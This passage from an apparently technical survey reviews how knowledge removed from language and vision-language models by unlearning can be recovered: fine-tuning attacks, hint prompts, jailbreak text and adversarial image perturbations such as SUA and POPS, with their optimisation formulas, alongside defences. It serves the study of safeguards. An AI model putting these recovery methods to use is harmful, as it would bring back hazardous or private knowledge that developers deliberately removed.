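If unlearning tends to hide knowledge, an alternative is never to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents about hazardous biology from some models' training data. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some of the flagged documents for the last phase of training.

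The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their hazardous-knowledge scores, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting). But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and an attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable training text would be the harder part of an attack. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it.

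Another of their attacks suggests that multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery. The researchers tuned changes to the models' internal vectors on 32 questions and tested them on the rest. These changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but didn't work when each answer was scored separately, without showing the other choices. The filtered models were trained on very little of the relevant material, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack tuned the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The scores rose even though the researchers had already excluded questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. An adversarial image could also raise scores this way without recovering knowledge.

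### Copying an unlearned model's behaviour into a new one

Filtering requires retraining a model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar protection with less compute. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities.

They began with small models of 100 million parameters. One had learned English and Korean, and another, the retain-only model, had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model and a student with random starting weights to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages. The bilingual model's outputs became nearly indistinguishable from the English-only model's. When they then trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. Closely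 matching a retain-only model's outputs therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

This suggests a practical method, which is to apply ordinary unlearning first and then distil the result into a fresh model. Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, that damages the unlearned model and uses distillation to repair it. If $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

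$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N .$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 erases more of the old weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. Damaging the weights more made the model more resistant to relearning, but the damage took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% as much computation.

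The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B, an existing open model, more resistant to relearning in tests with seven set-ups. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text for distillation, only 0.015% as much as in pretraining.

### Training against attacks on internal vectors

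Latent adversarial training builds an attack into unlearning. At each step, an optimiser changes the model's internal vectors to bring out the forbidden knowledge, and the model learns not to output it despite those changes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) added this to gradient ascent and RMU, then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on just two examples.

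This small attack undid most of the unlearning. It raised Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions after gradient ascent from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the original model's 62.5%. With latent adversarial training, the score rose from 26.9% to 55.4%. For RMU, the score after the attack was 50.3% without latent adversarial training and 43.0% with it, but with only three runs of each, the difference could be chance. Che and colleagues found no benefit on Llama 3, where the strongest attack raised RMU's score to 57% without latent adversarial training and 64% with it. Latent adversarial training has the weakest evidence of the three approaches.

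### Relearning tests in 2026

Newer methods resist relearning better, but many of the tests still can't distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that becomes less effective when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forget set for one epoch. Because that attack supplies the facts it tests, the result doesn't show whether they had survived unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test instead, and reports that its method markedly lowers accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after unlearning. On one part of TOFU, this stage reduced recovery for every method tested, although recovery still rose as the attacker used more of the forgotten data.

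*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the unlearning methods that looked best before relearning tended to allow the most recovery afterwards. In a Zephyr model damaged by gradient ascent, relearning raised forget-set accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. General accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, so much of the apparent recovery of unlearned knowledge was probably repair of the model's general abilities.

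The most encouraging comparison is in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which changes how the optimiser updates the model's weight matrices during unlearning. The paper retrained each unlearned model and a retain-only model on a tenth of the forget set, then measured how much of an answer each had to be given before it could complete the rest. The new version of NPO stayed close to the retain-only model throughout, as expected if the knowledge had been removed, though a larger attack might still reveal a difference.

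## Recovering facts with rephrased images, added context or retraining (2025 to 2026)

Researchers have brought back some of the missing answers from unlearned VLMs in three ways that don't require optimising pixels: showing the model a different picture of the same thing, adding a hint to the question, and briefly retraining the model. In many cases, though, the answer could have come from the new picture, the hint or the retraining data. None of the three main studies compared its results with a retain-only model.

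### New pictures of the same thing

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) introduced UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark of 500 questions about photographs, in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*. The questions come from OK-VQA, an older collection whose questions require knowledge beyond what the picture shows. They kept only questions that had one-token answers and that LLaVA-1.5 already answered correctly. Unlike MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, UnLOK-VQA therefore tests knowledge from the model's original training. To delete an answer, the researchers made a small change to one layer of the language model.

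The black-box attacks try to recover the deleted answer by varying the photograph and the question. Each photograph has three variants: the original with added noise, a copy with an irrelevant object repainted, and a new picture that an image generator made from a description. Each question also has three variants: one with a harmless opening added, a paraphrase, and one with a jailbreak text added. An attack succeeds if the right answer is among 20 candidates.

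A white-box attack looks for the answer in the model's layers. A language model builds up its prediction layer by layer, and a technique called the logit lens converts the vector at any layer into word probabilities. The attack takes the most probable words from each layer as candidate answers.

The table gives success rates in percent for the hardest picture and question variants, used separately and together, and for the white-box attack.

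| How the researchers deleted the answer | New picture | Jailbreak text | Both | Reading the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to give an empty reply, such as "I don't know" | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Teaching a false answer | 36.6 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 42.3 |
| Lowering the answer's probability | 32.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, also using reworded questions | 20.3 | 23.7 | 32.2 | 15.9 |
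| Making the layers' predictions uncertain | 30.4 | 40.2 | 43.1 | 18.5 |
| Keeping the answer out of the layers' top predictions | 5.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 3.6 |

Models that gave empty replies were the least protected. A second white-box attack, which looks for words whose probability rises or falls sharply between layers, recovered 93.0% of the answers from them. This fits the earlier evidence that a model trained to decline a question usually still contains the answer.

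Patil and colleagues conclude that changing both the picture and the question works better than changing either alone. The advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table, because their separate results by difficulty level give different figures for the jailbreak text. In those results, the jailbreak text succeeded 46.3% of the time against the method that lowers the answer's probability, and 14.6% against the strongest method. If those figures are right, adding a new picture made almost no difference. A completely new picture was also barely more effective than the original with added noise (32.0% versus 29.6%).

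A bigger problem is that the picture sometimes shows the answer. For a question about what problem someone would have taking a suitcase on a plane, the answer is the cat lying in it. For another about the habitat in a photograph, the answer is a forest. When the researchers generated new pictures, they gave the image generator the correct answer so that the pictures would still fit it. A model could therefore lose the deleted association and still answer correctly by naming what is in the picture, especially with 20 guesses. Chen and colleagues later used rephrased images in tests that included a retain-only model.

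Another of Patil and colleagues' attacks avoids part of this problem. They fine-tuned the edited models on random, unrelated data and then read the layers again. For the editing method that lowers the answer's probability, attack success rose from 30.0% to 41.2%. The new data couldn't have taught the model the deleted answers, so the edit had probably suppressed something the model still had. But that could have been the ability to name a cat in the image rather than a stored fact.

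### Removing the answer from internal states

Head projection, the strongest defence in the table, trains the model until the deleted answer is no longer among the most probable words at a chosen set of layers or in the final output. The layer-reading attack then failed, which is unsurprising because the defence trains against the same measurement. The attack that looks for sharp changes between layers still succeeded 13.3% of the time.

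The success rate of the combined black-box attack fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, which is more impressive because the training didn't use the rephrased pictures or questions. The side effects were small. Accuracy on random other questions changed by 3.2 percentage points, and accuracy on the same questions with pictures that called for a different answer changed by less than one point.

The defence was much less effective when the researchers edited the projector instead of the language model, and the combined attack then succeeded 57.3% of the time. They think this is because the projector acts before the model has combined the picture with its stored knowledge. They also found that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA resisted attacks better than the 7-billion-parameter version, although they tested this with only two attacks and one deletion method.

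### Leaks between text and pictures

A VLM may be able to retrieve the same fact from a face or a written name, so unlearning with only one kind of input can leave the fact accessible through the other. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) want a model to stop recognising a person in pictures but still answer text questions about them. They change only the vision encoder and projector, not the language model. If a deletion request covers the facts themselves, a developer would also have to unlearn them in text.

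In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured accidental leaks of harmful answers rather than facts about people. They applied unlearning to LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS using either text or images. Unlearning with text carried over well to images. A safety classifier judged fewer than 0.5% of each model's replies to FigStep's images harmful.

Unlearning with images carried over less reliably to text questions. The test had only 72 of these questions. After unlearning, LLaVA still gave harmful answers to ten of them (13.9%, down from 36.1%), IDEFICS to seven (9.7%) and InstructBLIP to two (2.8%). Balaji and colleagues then limited the unlearning to the parts of the network that most affected both image and text inputs, which reduced LLaVA's harmful answers to one (1.4%).

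Even the successful transfer from text to pictures was fragile. The researchers made 90 more images of written requests in a wider range of styles, including role play and other languages, and these brought back 58 to 69% of the harmful behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. However, their training objective also taught the models a fixed refusal. The images may have only bypassed that refusal, as FigStep does on ordinary models, in which case the result is not evidence that knowledge had survived.

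### Hints about three forgotten celebrities

Lin and colleagues tested whether hints or retraining could restore the unlearned names of real people. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, with 500 photographs of each of ten public figures. They applied 13 unlearning methods, each meant to make the model forget three of the figures (Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne) and keep recognising the other seven. They then asked each resulting model to name the person in a photograph.

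The context attack put a sentence about the person's career before the question. The hint for Ferguson, for example, described a veteran football coach without naming him. The retraining attacks fine-tuned the unlearned model on photographs of the forgotten people or on unrelated pictures.

The table shows how often six of the unlearned models named the right person. Each cell lists the percentage for the forgotten people, then the percentage for the retained people.

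| Model | No attack | With a hint | Retrained on 1% of the forget set | Retrained on 200 unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.3 / 81.1 | 89.7 / 95.0 | not tested | not tested |
| RMU | 46.0 / 40.6 | 79.3 / 79.9 | 77.7 / 73.9 | 71.0 / 79.0 |
| SLUG | 4.3 / 21.3 | 32.7 / 57.9 | 87.0 / 82.0 | 11.3 / 50.3 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 / 40.3 | 15.0 / 65.6 | 78.3 / 82.7 | 13.7 / 69.4 |
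| UNDIAL | 0.3 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 11.7 | 14.7 / 64.9 | 27.3 / 97.1 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 / 86.9 | 0.0 / 96.7 | 0.3 / 85.9 | 0.3 / 98.9 |
| HFRU | 0.3 / 99.1 | 0.3 / 99.9 | 15.7 / 99.9 | 0.3 / 99.6 |

Lin and colleagues take the gains from hints as evidence that the link between face and name had survived. But a hint also made the original model about 12 points more accurate, because knowing someone's job narrows down who they could be. With RMU, SLUG and RAZOR, hints helped more with the retained people than with the forgotten ones. These three methods had damaged the model's general ability to name people, and the hints seem to have made up for some of that damage.

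Hints had no effect on MMUnlearner or HFRU, the two methods in the table that least harmed recognition of the retained people. HFRU retrains the vision encoder so that it no longer links the forgotten faces to their names.

Asking a yes-or-no question was often more effective than giving a hint. When asked whether a photograph showed the named person, RAZOR's model answered yes for 93.0% of the forgotten people's photographs and SLUG's for 88.7%, compared with 4.0% for HFRU. But every question used the correct name, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% even if it had forgotten everyone. The test also needed questions with wrong names to rule this out.

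### Retraining on the original model's answers

After retraining on 1% of the forget set, SLUG's model named the person in 87.0% of the forgotten people's photographs, up from 4.3%. If the 1% refers to the training photographs, the retraining used about a dozen of them.

The labels for those pictures came from the original model. For a photograph $x$ and question $t$, Lin and colleagues used the label

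$$y^{*} = f_{\theta}(x,t),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model before unlearning. They then trained the unlearned model to give that answer. The original model named the forgotten people correctly about three-quarters of the time, so most labels probably included the very names that the attack was supposed to recover. A model that had never known these people could also learn three names from such labels.

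The results for the retained people are more informative, because the retraining set contained no photographs of them. SLUG's score for them still rose from 21.3% to 82.0%. Their names must still have been stored in the model, and retraining on other people reversed the damage from unlearning. Some of the forgotten names probably came back in the same way, but this experiment can't show how many. Retraining on Ferguson's photographs and testing on Christie's and Osborne's would have been a better experiment, similar to the one Deeb and Roger used for text.

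With more retraining data, the models seem to have simply learned the three names. After retraining on the whole forget set, HFRU's model named the forgotten people 98.0% of the time but the retained people only 6.6%. This is consistent with the model giving one of the three names for every picture.

The unrelated pictures are a much better test of whether knowledge survived, because their labels couldn't supply the names. They came from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of everyday subjects. Lin and colleagues conclude that this retraining harms retained knowledge instead of restoring forgotten knowledge. That is true of most methods and of larger amounts of data, but there are clear exceptions in their results with 200 pictures.

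UNDIAL's model named only 0.3% of the forgotten people after unlearning, but 27.3% after further training on 200 unrelated pictures. A model could score 33% on the forgotten people by giving the same forgotten name to every photograph, but this one also named 97.1% of the retained people correctly, so it was not doing that. Rewording the question raised the RMU model's score on the forgotten people from 2.0% to 77.7%, close to the original model's 83.0%. At least for these two methods, many of the names were still in the models after unlearning. The gain from retraining faded with more training, and after 1,000 unrelated pictures UNDIAL's score was back to 0.3%.

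Wang and colleagues found much less recovery on invented people. They retrained three unlearned LLaVA models for five epochs on a fifth of the forgotten visual data. Accuracy on questions about the forgotten people rose by 8.3 percentage points for MMUnlearner, 4.3 for MANU, which removes selected neurons, and 1.3 for their own method. Because MANU had removed much less accuracy, the increases are easier to compare as shares of the accuracy each method had removed. Measured from the original model's 45.8%, those shares are about 50%, 60% and 8%.

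Here too, a rise in accuracy could be new learning. A small rise is hard to interpret because even an undamaged model that never knew these people should learn something from the same data. Chen and colleagues therefore retrain a retain-only model on the same data for the same amount of time. If the unlearned model improves substantially more than the retain-only model, some of the knowledge probably survived unlearning.

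### An attack that makes its own training data

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *POPS*, designed a retraining attack that doesn't use the forgotten facts. The attacker has the unlearned model, but not the original model or the forget set. The researchers call this grey-box access, although the attacker needs gradients and must be able to fine-tune the model, which usually means having the weights.

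The attack starts with 50 questions about retained people, whose answers the attacker knows. The attacker teaches these answers to a copy of the unlearned model, makes the copy unlearn them, and searches for a text suffix that brings them back:

$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{i=1}^{50} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, s) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{PPL}(s).$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture with a question, $y_i$ is the known answer, $s$ is the suffix and $p$ is the copy's probability for the answer. $\mathrm{PPL}(s)$ is the suffix's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to perplexity.

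The attacker then adds the suffix to questions about the forgotten people, collects the unlearned model's answers and fine-tunes about 0.1% of the model's parameters on them. Unlike Lin and colleagues' labels, these answers come from the unlearned model itself, so any correct facts must have been in its weights or been lucky guesses. This is the cleanest design of the three, but it is difficult to measure what it recovered.

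### Why the same attack recovers 82% or 33%

Li and colleagues report "near-complete recovery" on MLLMU-Bench, based on multiple-choice questions. LLaVA-1.5 answered 43.52% correctly before unlearning, 40.2% after gradient ascent and 42.9% after the attack. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the same three models scored 25.73%, 14.51% and 18.2%. The recovery rates are

$$\frac{42.9-40.2}{43.52-40.2} = \frac{2.70}{3.32} \approx 81\%, \qquad \frac{18.2-14.51}{25.73-14.51} = \frac{3.69}{11.22} \approx 33\%.$$

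(Li and colleagues give the first as 82%, probably because they used unrounded scores.) The attack gained more points on the fill-in questions, but its recovery rate there was less than half the multiple-choice rate. The multiple-choice rate is high mainly because unlearning had lowered that score by only 3.32 points.

Each multiple-choice question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 18.5 points above chance and the unlearned model 15.2 points above. By this measure, unlearning had removed very little, so there was little for an attack to recover. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the true answers raised its score to only 43.05%, barely more than the attack achieved without those answers. On the fill-in questions, the same fine-tuning raised the score to 23.78%, compared with 18.2% for the attack.

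Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice accuracy is their least sensitive measure. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, fill-in accuracy wasn't much better at detecting whether a model ever learned the facts, so the 33% is uncertain too.

The pattern is the same across benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent for models unlearned with gradient ascent.

| Test | Original | Unlearned | After POPS | Points gained | Recovery rate |
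|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench, multiple choice | 43.52 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 2.7 | 81% |
| MLLMU-Bench, fill-in | 25.73 | 14.51 | 18.2 | 3.7 | 33% |
| UnLOK-VQA | 89.2 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 1.7 | 45% |
| CLEAR | 76.7 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 2.2 | 17% |

The attack gained 1.7 to 3.7 points each time, while the recovery rate ranged from 17% to 81%, depending mostly on how much unlearning had removed. On MLLMU-Bench, multiple-choice recovery was also above 80% for three other VLMs, with gains of 2.1 to 2.9 points. Repeated runs differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gains. But the runs don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

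Some of the gain probably came from general repair of the damage done by unlearning, because the attack also raised the fill-in score for retained people by 2.91 points, compared with 3.69 for forgotten people. Those gains reversed 37% of the drop that unlearning had caused for retained people and 33% of the drop for forgotten people. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, gives better evidence that the attack recovered forgotten knowledge, since it rose from 0.387 to 0.461 for forgotten people and fell slightly for retained people.

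In other tests, the attacked model scored higher than the original model. With one unlearning method, accuracy on the forget set was 42.0% before unlearning, 40.4% after it and 46.9% after the attack, a recovery rate of about 400%. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain this, and the attack may have made the model better at answering this kind of question. POPS probably recovered some facts, but calling the recovery "near-complete" is much too strong.

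### POPS without images, and two partial defences

Li and colleagues argue that the attack depends on links between faces and facts. To test this, they removed the images from both the suffix search and the fine-tuning. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 39.2% to 33.1%, whereas with images it rose to 42.9%.

The images clearly mattered, but this doesn't show that they led the model to forgotten facts. The attack without images left the model worse than before, perhaps because fine-tuning on text alone hurt its performance on questions with pictures. Overlap in wording is also hard to interpret, because with images it rose from 0.436 to 0.551, well above the original model's 0.457. A better control would use photographs of the wrong people, which would keep the format the same and remove only the link to the forgotten person.

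Two defences reduced the recovery rate but did not stop the attack. Adding head projection to gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice recovery rate to 57%, and unlearning five rewordings of each example lowered it to 41%. The difference in points is much smaller: the attack gained 2.7 points with no defence, 2.5 with head projection and 1.9 with rewordings. Much of the apparent protection comes from the defended models' lower starting scores, which make the denominator of the recovery rate larger. The rewordings also took five times as much training.

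Stronger unlearning stopped the attack. After a second epoch of gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set was 32.2%, and POPS lowered it to 28.2%. But by then accuracy on the retained people had also dropped, from 43.6% to 26.9%, barely better than guessing.

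## One image perturbation that brings back unlearned facts (2025)

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an adversarial image can recover unlearned knowledge. They added the same faint pattern of pixel changes to every photograph, without changing the unlearned model's weights or the user's question. With the pattern added, a model that had almost stopped answering questions about a group of invented people answered about a fifth of those questions correctly.

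Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had hidden the facts without erasing them. Their results make it likely that some facts survived, but the pattern may have produced part of the gain just by getting a damaged model to answer properly again.

### An attacker who already has some of the forgotten data

SUA (Stealthy Unlearning Attack) assumes that the attacker has some examples from the forget set, each with its photograph, question and answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get these from data that was once public or that someone leaked, or by carrying out the unlearning on an open model. The attacker could also use membership inference to work out which private data a developer trained on, and then ask the developer to remove it.

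An attacker gains nothing by recovering the answers to the examples used to tune the perturbation, because the attacker already knows them. The risk is that the same perturbation might also work on photographs of other people in the forget set, whose data the developer had agreed to delete.

The core of the attack is a search for one universal perturbation $\delta$ that makes the forgotten answers likely:

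$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{i} \log p_u(y_i \mid x_i + \delta,\; t_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{12}{255}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $t_i$ a question about the person in it, $y_i$ the correct answer, and $p_u$ the unlearned model's probability for that answer. This limit is tighter than those for Qi and colleagues' altered panda images, and the photographs look almost the same with and without the pattern.

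The search uses projected gradient descent, as the image jailbreaks did, but its target outputs are the unlearned facts. A correct answer to a question used in the tuning may have come from the perturbation, so only questions left out of the tuning can show that the model still had the facts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a grey-box version, which estimates the gradient from pairs of queries:

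$$\nabla L(\delta) \approx \frac{L(\delta + \beta u) - L(\delta - \beta u)}{2\beta}\; u .$$

$L$ is the loss the attacker wants to lower, $u$ is a random pattern and $\beta$ is a small number. The two queries show whether adding a little of $u$ lowers or raises $L$. The search is slow because an image for LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 values, and a random direction among that many is nearly at right angles to the most useful one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many queries they used.

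### From 22 correct answers to 124

The researchers used two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and Idefics2 (8 billion). They trained each model on a forget set and a retain set from MLLMU-Bench, with 1,200 examples in each, then used gradient difference or NPO to make it unlearn the forget set. They tuned the perturbation on 600 forget-set examples and tested it on the other 600.

For fill-in questions, the model saw a photograph and had to complete a sentence about the person's job, home or hobbies. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. For free answers, GPT-4o gave each reply a factuality score from 0 (nonsense or completely wrong) to 4 (fully correct). (Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodal Large Language Model Truly Unlearn?*, the first preprint of the study, put the top of the scale at 5, but the scores are the same and the grading instructions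 stop at 4.)

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 after gradient difference.

| Model and attack | Fill-in accuracy (%) | Factuality (0 to 4) | Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.00 | 2.62 | 0.476 |
| Unlearned, no attack | 3.67 | 0.56 | 0.142 |
| Random noise in the image | 4.33 | 0.58 | 0.142 |
| Best of six sampled answers | 4.17 | 0.70 | 0.146 |
| Best answer to six rewordings | 4.67 | 0.74 | 0.159 |
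| FigStep | 5.83 | 1.02 | 0.180 |
| Ten tuned text tokens | 7.17 | 0.97 | 0.187 |
| SUA, grey-box | 7.83 | 1.24 | 0.192 |
| SUA, white-box | 20.67 | 2.05 | 0.308 |
| SUA with tuned text | 21.33 | 2.20 | 0.316 |

The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 600. On that basis, the original model answered 336 questions correctly, the unlearned model 22, and the attacked model 124. FigStep, which puts the request into a picture as text, produced only 35 correct answers. Adding tuned text to the perturbation produced four more correct answers than the perturbation alone.

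The grey-box attack reached 47 correct answers, 25 more than with no attack but less than half the white-box attack's gain. A company that hides its model's weights would therefore be much better protected against this version of the attack, though an attacker with more queries might do better.

SUA also held up against two defences, with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Has the attack recovered 32% or 72%?

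The recovery rate depends heavily on which score goes into the formula. For fill-in accuracy and factuality, the rates are

$$\frac{20.67 - 3.67}{56.00 - 3.67} = \frac{17.00}{52.33} \approx 32\%, \qquad \frac{2.05 - 0.56}{2.62 - 0.56} = \frac{1.49}{2.06} \approx 72\%.$$

The recovery rate is about 50% when measured by overlap in wording. The denominators are large, unlike in the POPS experiments, so one extra point of fill-in accuracy changes the recovery rate by only about two percentage points.

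The factuality score rises more easily because it gives credit for partly correct answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model answered a question about a woman's hobby with a row of dashes. On GPT-4o's scale, nonsense like this scores 0, while a fluent answer with major errors scores 1. If the attack had turned half the answers from nonsense into fluent but badly wrong ones, without recovering any facts, the average would have risen by 0.5, nearly a quarter of the drop caused by unlearning.

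The results for retained people suggest that the factuality score is a poor measure of how many facts a model knows. The unlearned model scored 2.56 on retained people, almost the same as the original model's 2.62 on forgotten people, but its fill-in accuracy was only 26.33%, compared with the original model's 56.00%. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups contain different people. Still, the factuality scores were nearly equal when one accuracy was less than half the other, so they can't support a claim that the attack recovered 72% of the lost knowledge.

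The 32% is the better estimate, though exact matching has problems too. It marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently, and it counts a lucky guess as correct.

The original model's 56.00% is also unusually high. Liu and colleagues, who created MLLMU-Bench, trained the same version of LLaVA-1.5 for three epochs and got fill-in accuracies of about 26 to 27% on the people to be forgotten. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have trained the model for longer, which would have stored the facts more firmly before unlearning began.

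### Another unlearning method, benchmark and model

The attack had a similar effect in the other settings. The next table also gives recovery rates after NPO, calculated from the original LLaVA-1.5 scores. Zhang and colleagues don't give the original scores for Idefics2.

| Setting | Measure | Unlearned | FigStep | SUA, grey-box | SUA, white-box | Recovery rate (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
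| LLaVA-1.5, MLLMU-Bench, NPO | Fill-in accuracy (%) | 7.33 | 11.17 | 12.83 | 22.23 | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MLLMU-Bench, NPO | Factuality | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.42 | 1.69 | 56% |
| Idefics2, MLLMU-Bench | Fill-in accuracy (%) | 5.33 | 9.17 | 8.50 | 23.50 | unknown |
| Idefics2, MLLMU-Bench | Factuality | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.83 | unknown |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLEAR, gradient difference | Factuality | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 47% |
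| LLaVA-1.5, CLEAR, gradient difference | ROUGE-L | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.315 | 28% |

White-box SUA raised fill-in accuracy by 15 to 18 points in all three MLLMU-Bench tests, so the result doesn't depend on one unlearning method or one model. The grey-box version is less consistent. Under this attack, Idefics2 filled in slightly fewer blanks correctly than it did under FigStep, which needs no access to the model's output scores.

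After NPO, the attack restored about 90% of the lost overlap in wording (from 0.124 to 0.440, with the original model at 0.476) but only 31% of the lost fill-in accuracy. An answer such as "The individual in the image attended the University of Edinburgh" shares most of its words with the same sentence about another university. The attacked model may therefore have recovered the phrasing it learned in training while still getting many of the facts wrong.

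### Does the split separate people or only questions?

The test is much more convincing if the 600 tuning examples and the 600 test examples show different people. Otherwise, the attacker might tune the perturbation on a sentence that gives someone's job and then test it on a sentence with the same job left blank. Liu and colleagues wrote the questions from a limited list of attributes for each person, such as home and employment, so two questions about one person can easily have the same answer.

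Zhang and colleagues don't say how they divided the examples. In the abstract they refer to "unseen images", which could mean unseen people, since MLLMU-Bench's forget set has one portrait per person. But they also mention unseen samples, which could be new questions about the same portraits. In CLEAR, each author has several pictures, so an unseen image could show a person already seen in another picture.

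*SIEVE* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, notes that MLLMU-Bench's forget and retain sets can contain several questions about the same person and image. The same must be true of Zhang and colleagues' forget and retain sets, which contain 2,400 examples between them. MLLMU-Bench has only 500 invented people, so that is an average of at least 4.8 examples per person if they all come from those profiles. If each forgotten person had just four questions and the researchers split the questions at random into tuning and test halves, about 88% of the test questions would be about someone who was also in the tuning half.

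Another of their experiments makes this much less of a problem. They tuned perturbations on only 1, 5 or 10 examples and report that these were also very effective. MLLMU-Bench's totals work out to 18 questions per picture, so a single tuning example could share its portrait with at most 17 of the 600 test questions, and ten examples with at most 170. Most test questions must have been about people the attacker had no data on.

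A few examples also can't contain hundreds of different answers. With 600 tuning examples, the perturbation could have made common answers more likely for everyone, because MLLMU-Bench has only 145 jobs for its 653 people. That doesn't explain the results of a perturbation tuned on one example. The same reasoning applies to Łucki and colleagues' text prefix, which they tuned on six questions.

So most of the correct answers almost certainly came from facts still in the model or from improved guessing, not from information in the perturbation.

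### Restoring facts or restoring the ability to answer

The perturbation also slightly improved answers about retained people, whom the model was not supposed to forget. Fill-in accuracy rose from 26.33% to 28.67% (316 to 344 correct answers out of 1,200). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation may act as a soft prompt that makes the model follow instructions more faithfully. If so, some of the improvement on forgotten people could have the same cause.

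A few examples would be enough to improve the model's answering in general. Training on one well-formed answer might produce a perturbation that makes the model give short, relevant completions, some of which would be correct guesses. The few-example result is therefore strong evidence that the answers weren't copied from the training examples, but it doesn't rule out this general improvement.

The unlearned model certainly needed repair. It answered with a row of dashes, whereas a working model that had never heard of the woman would have named some hobby. Gradient difference can also do a lot of damage outside the forget set. When Liu and colleagues used it to unlearn 10% of the people in MLLMU-Bench, fill-in accuracy fell from 26.97% to 18.79% for the forgotten people and from 28.49% to 17.55% for the retained ones.

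The gains suggest that general repair isn't the whole explanation. The attack raised accuracy by 17 points for forgotten people but only 2.3 for retained people. Zhang and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the retain set, but it had trained on both sets, so its accuracy there was probably close to 56% too. Unlearning would then have lowered accuracy on retained people by about 30 points. The attack restored roughly 8% of that loss, compared with 32% of the loss for forgotten people. A perturbation that only made the model answer better should have helped both groups more equally.

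But the damage may have differed between the two groups. Gradient difference pushes the model away from correct answers only on forget-set examples, so outputs such as the row of dashes may be common for forgotten people and rare for retained people. A perturbation that fixed only these outputs would also improve answers about forgotten people more. The researchers also tuned the perturbation only on forget-set examples.

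Results from Chen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often a model can fill in the blanks by guessing. Their retain-only model correctly filled in 12.50% of the blanks (12 of 96) about people it had never seen. Their model trained on those people filled in 13.54% (13 of 96), so in their experiment this measure hardly distinguished a model that had seen the facts from one that had not.

If a model that didn't know Zhang and colleagues' invented people would also score 12.50%, then the unlearned model's 3.67% was well below ignorance. Restoring ordinary guessing would account for about 9 of the 17 points that the attack gained. The other 8 points would be about 49 correct answers, and the recovery rate would be

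$$\frac{20.67 - 12.50}{56.00 - 12.50} \approx 19\%.$$

This is only an illustration, because the two studies trained their models differently and may not have used the same questions. If the guessing rate were lower, more of the correct answers could be recovered facts. But the illustration shows why 32% is probably too high an estimate of how much forgotten knowledge the perturbation brought back.

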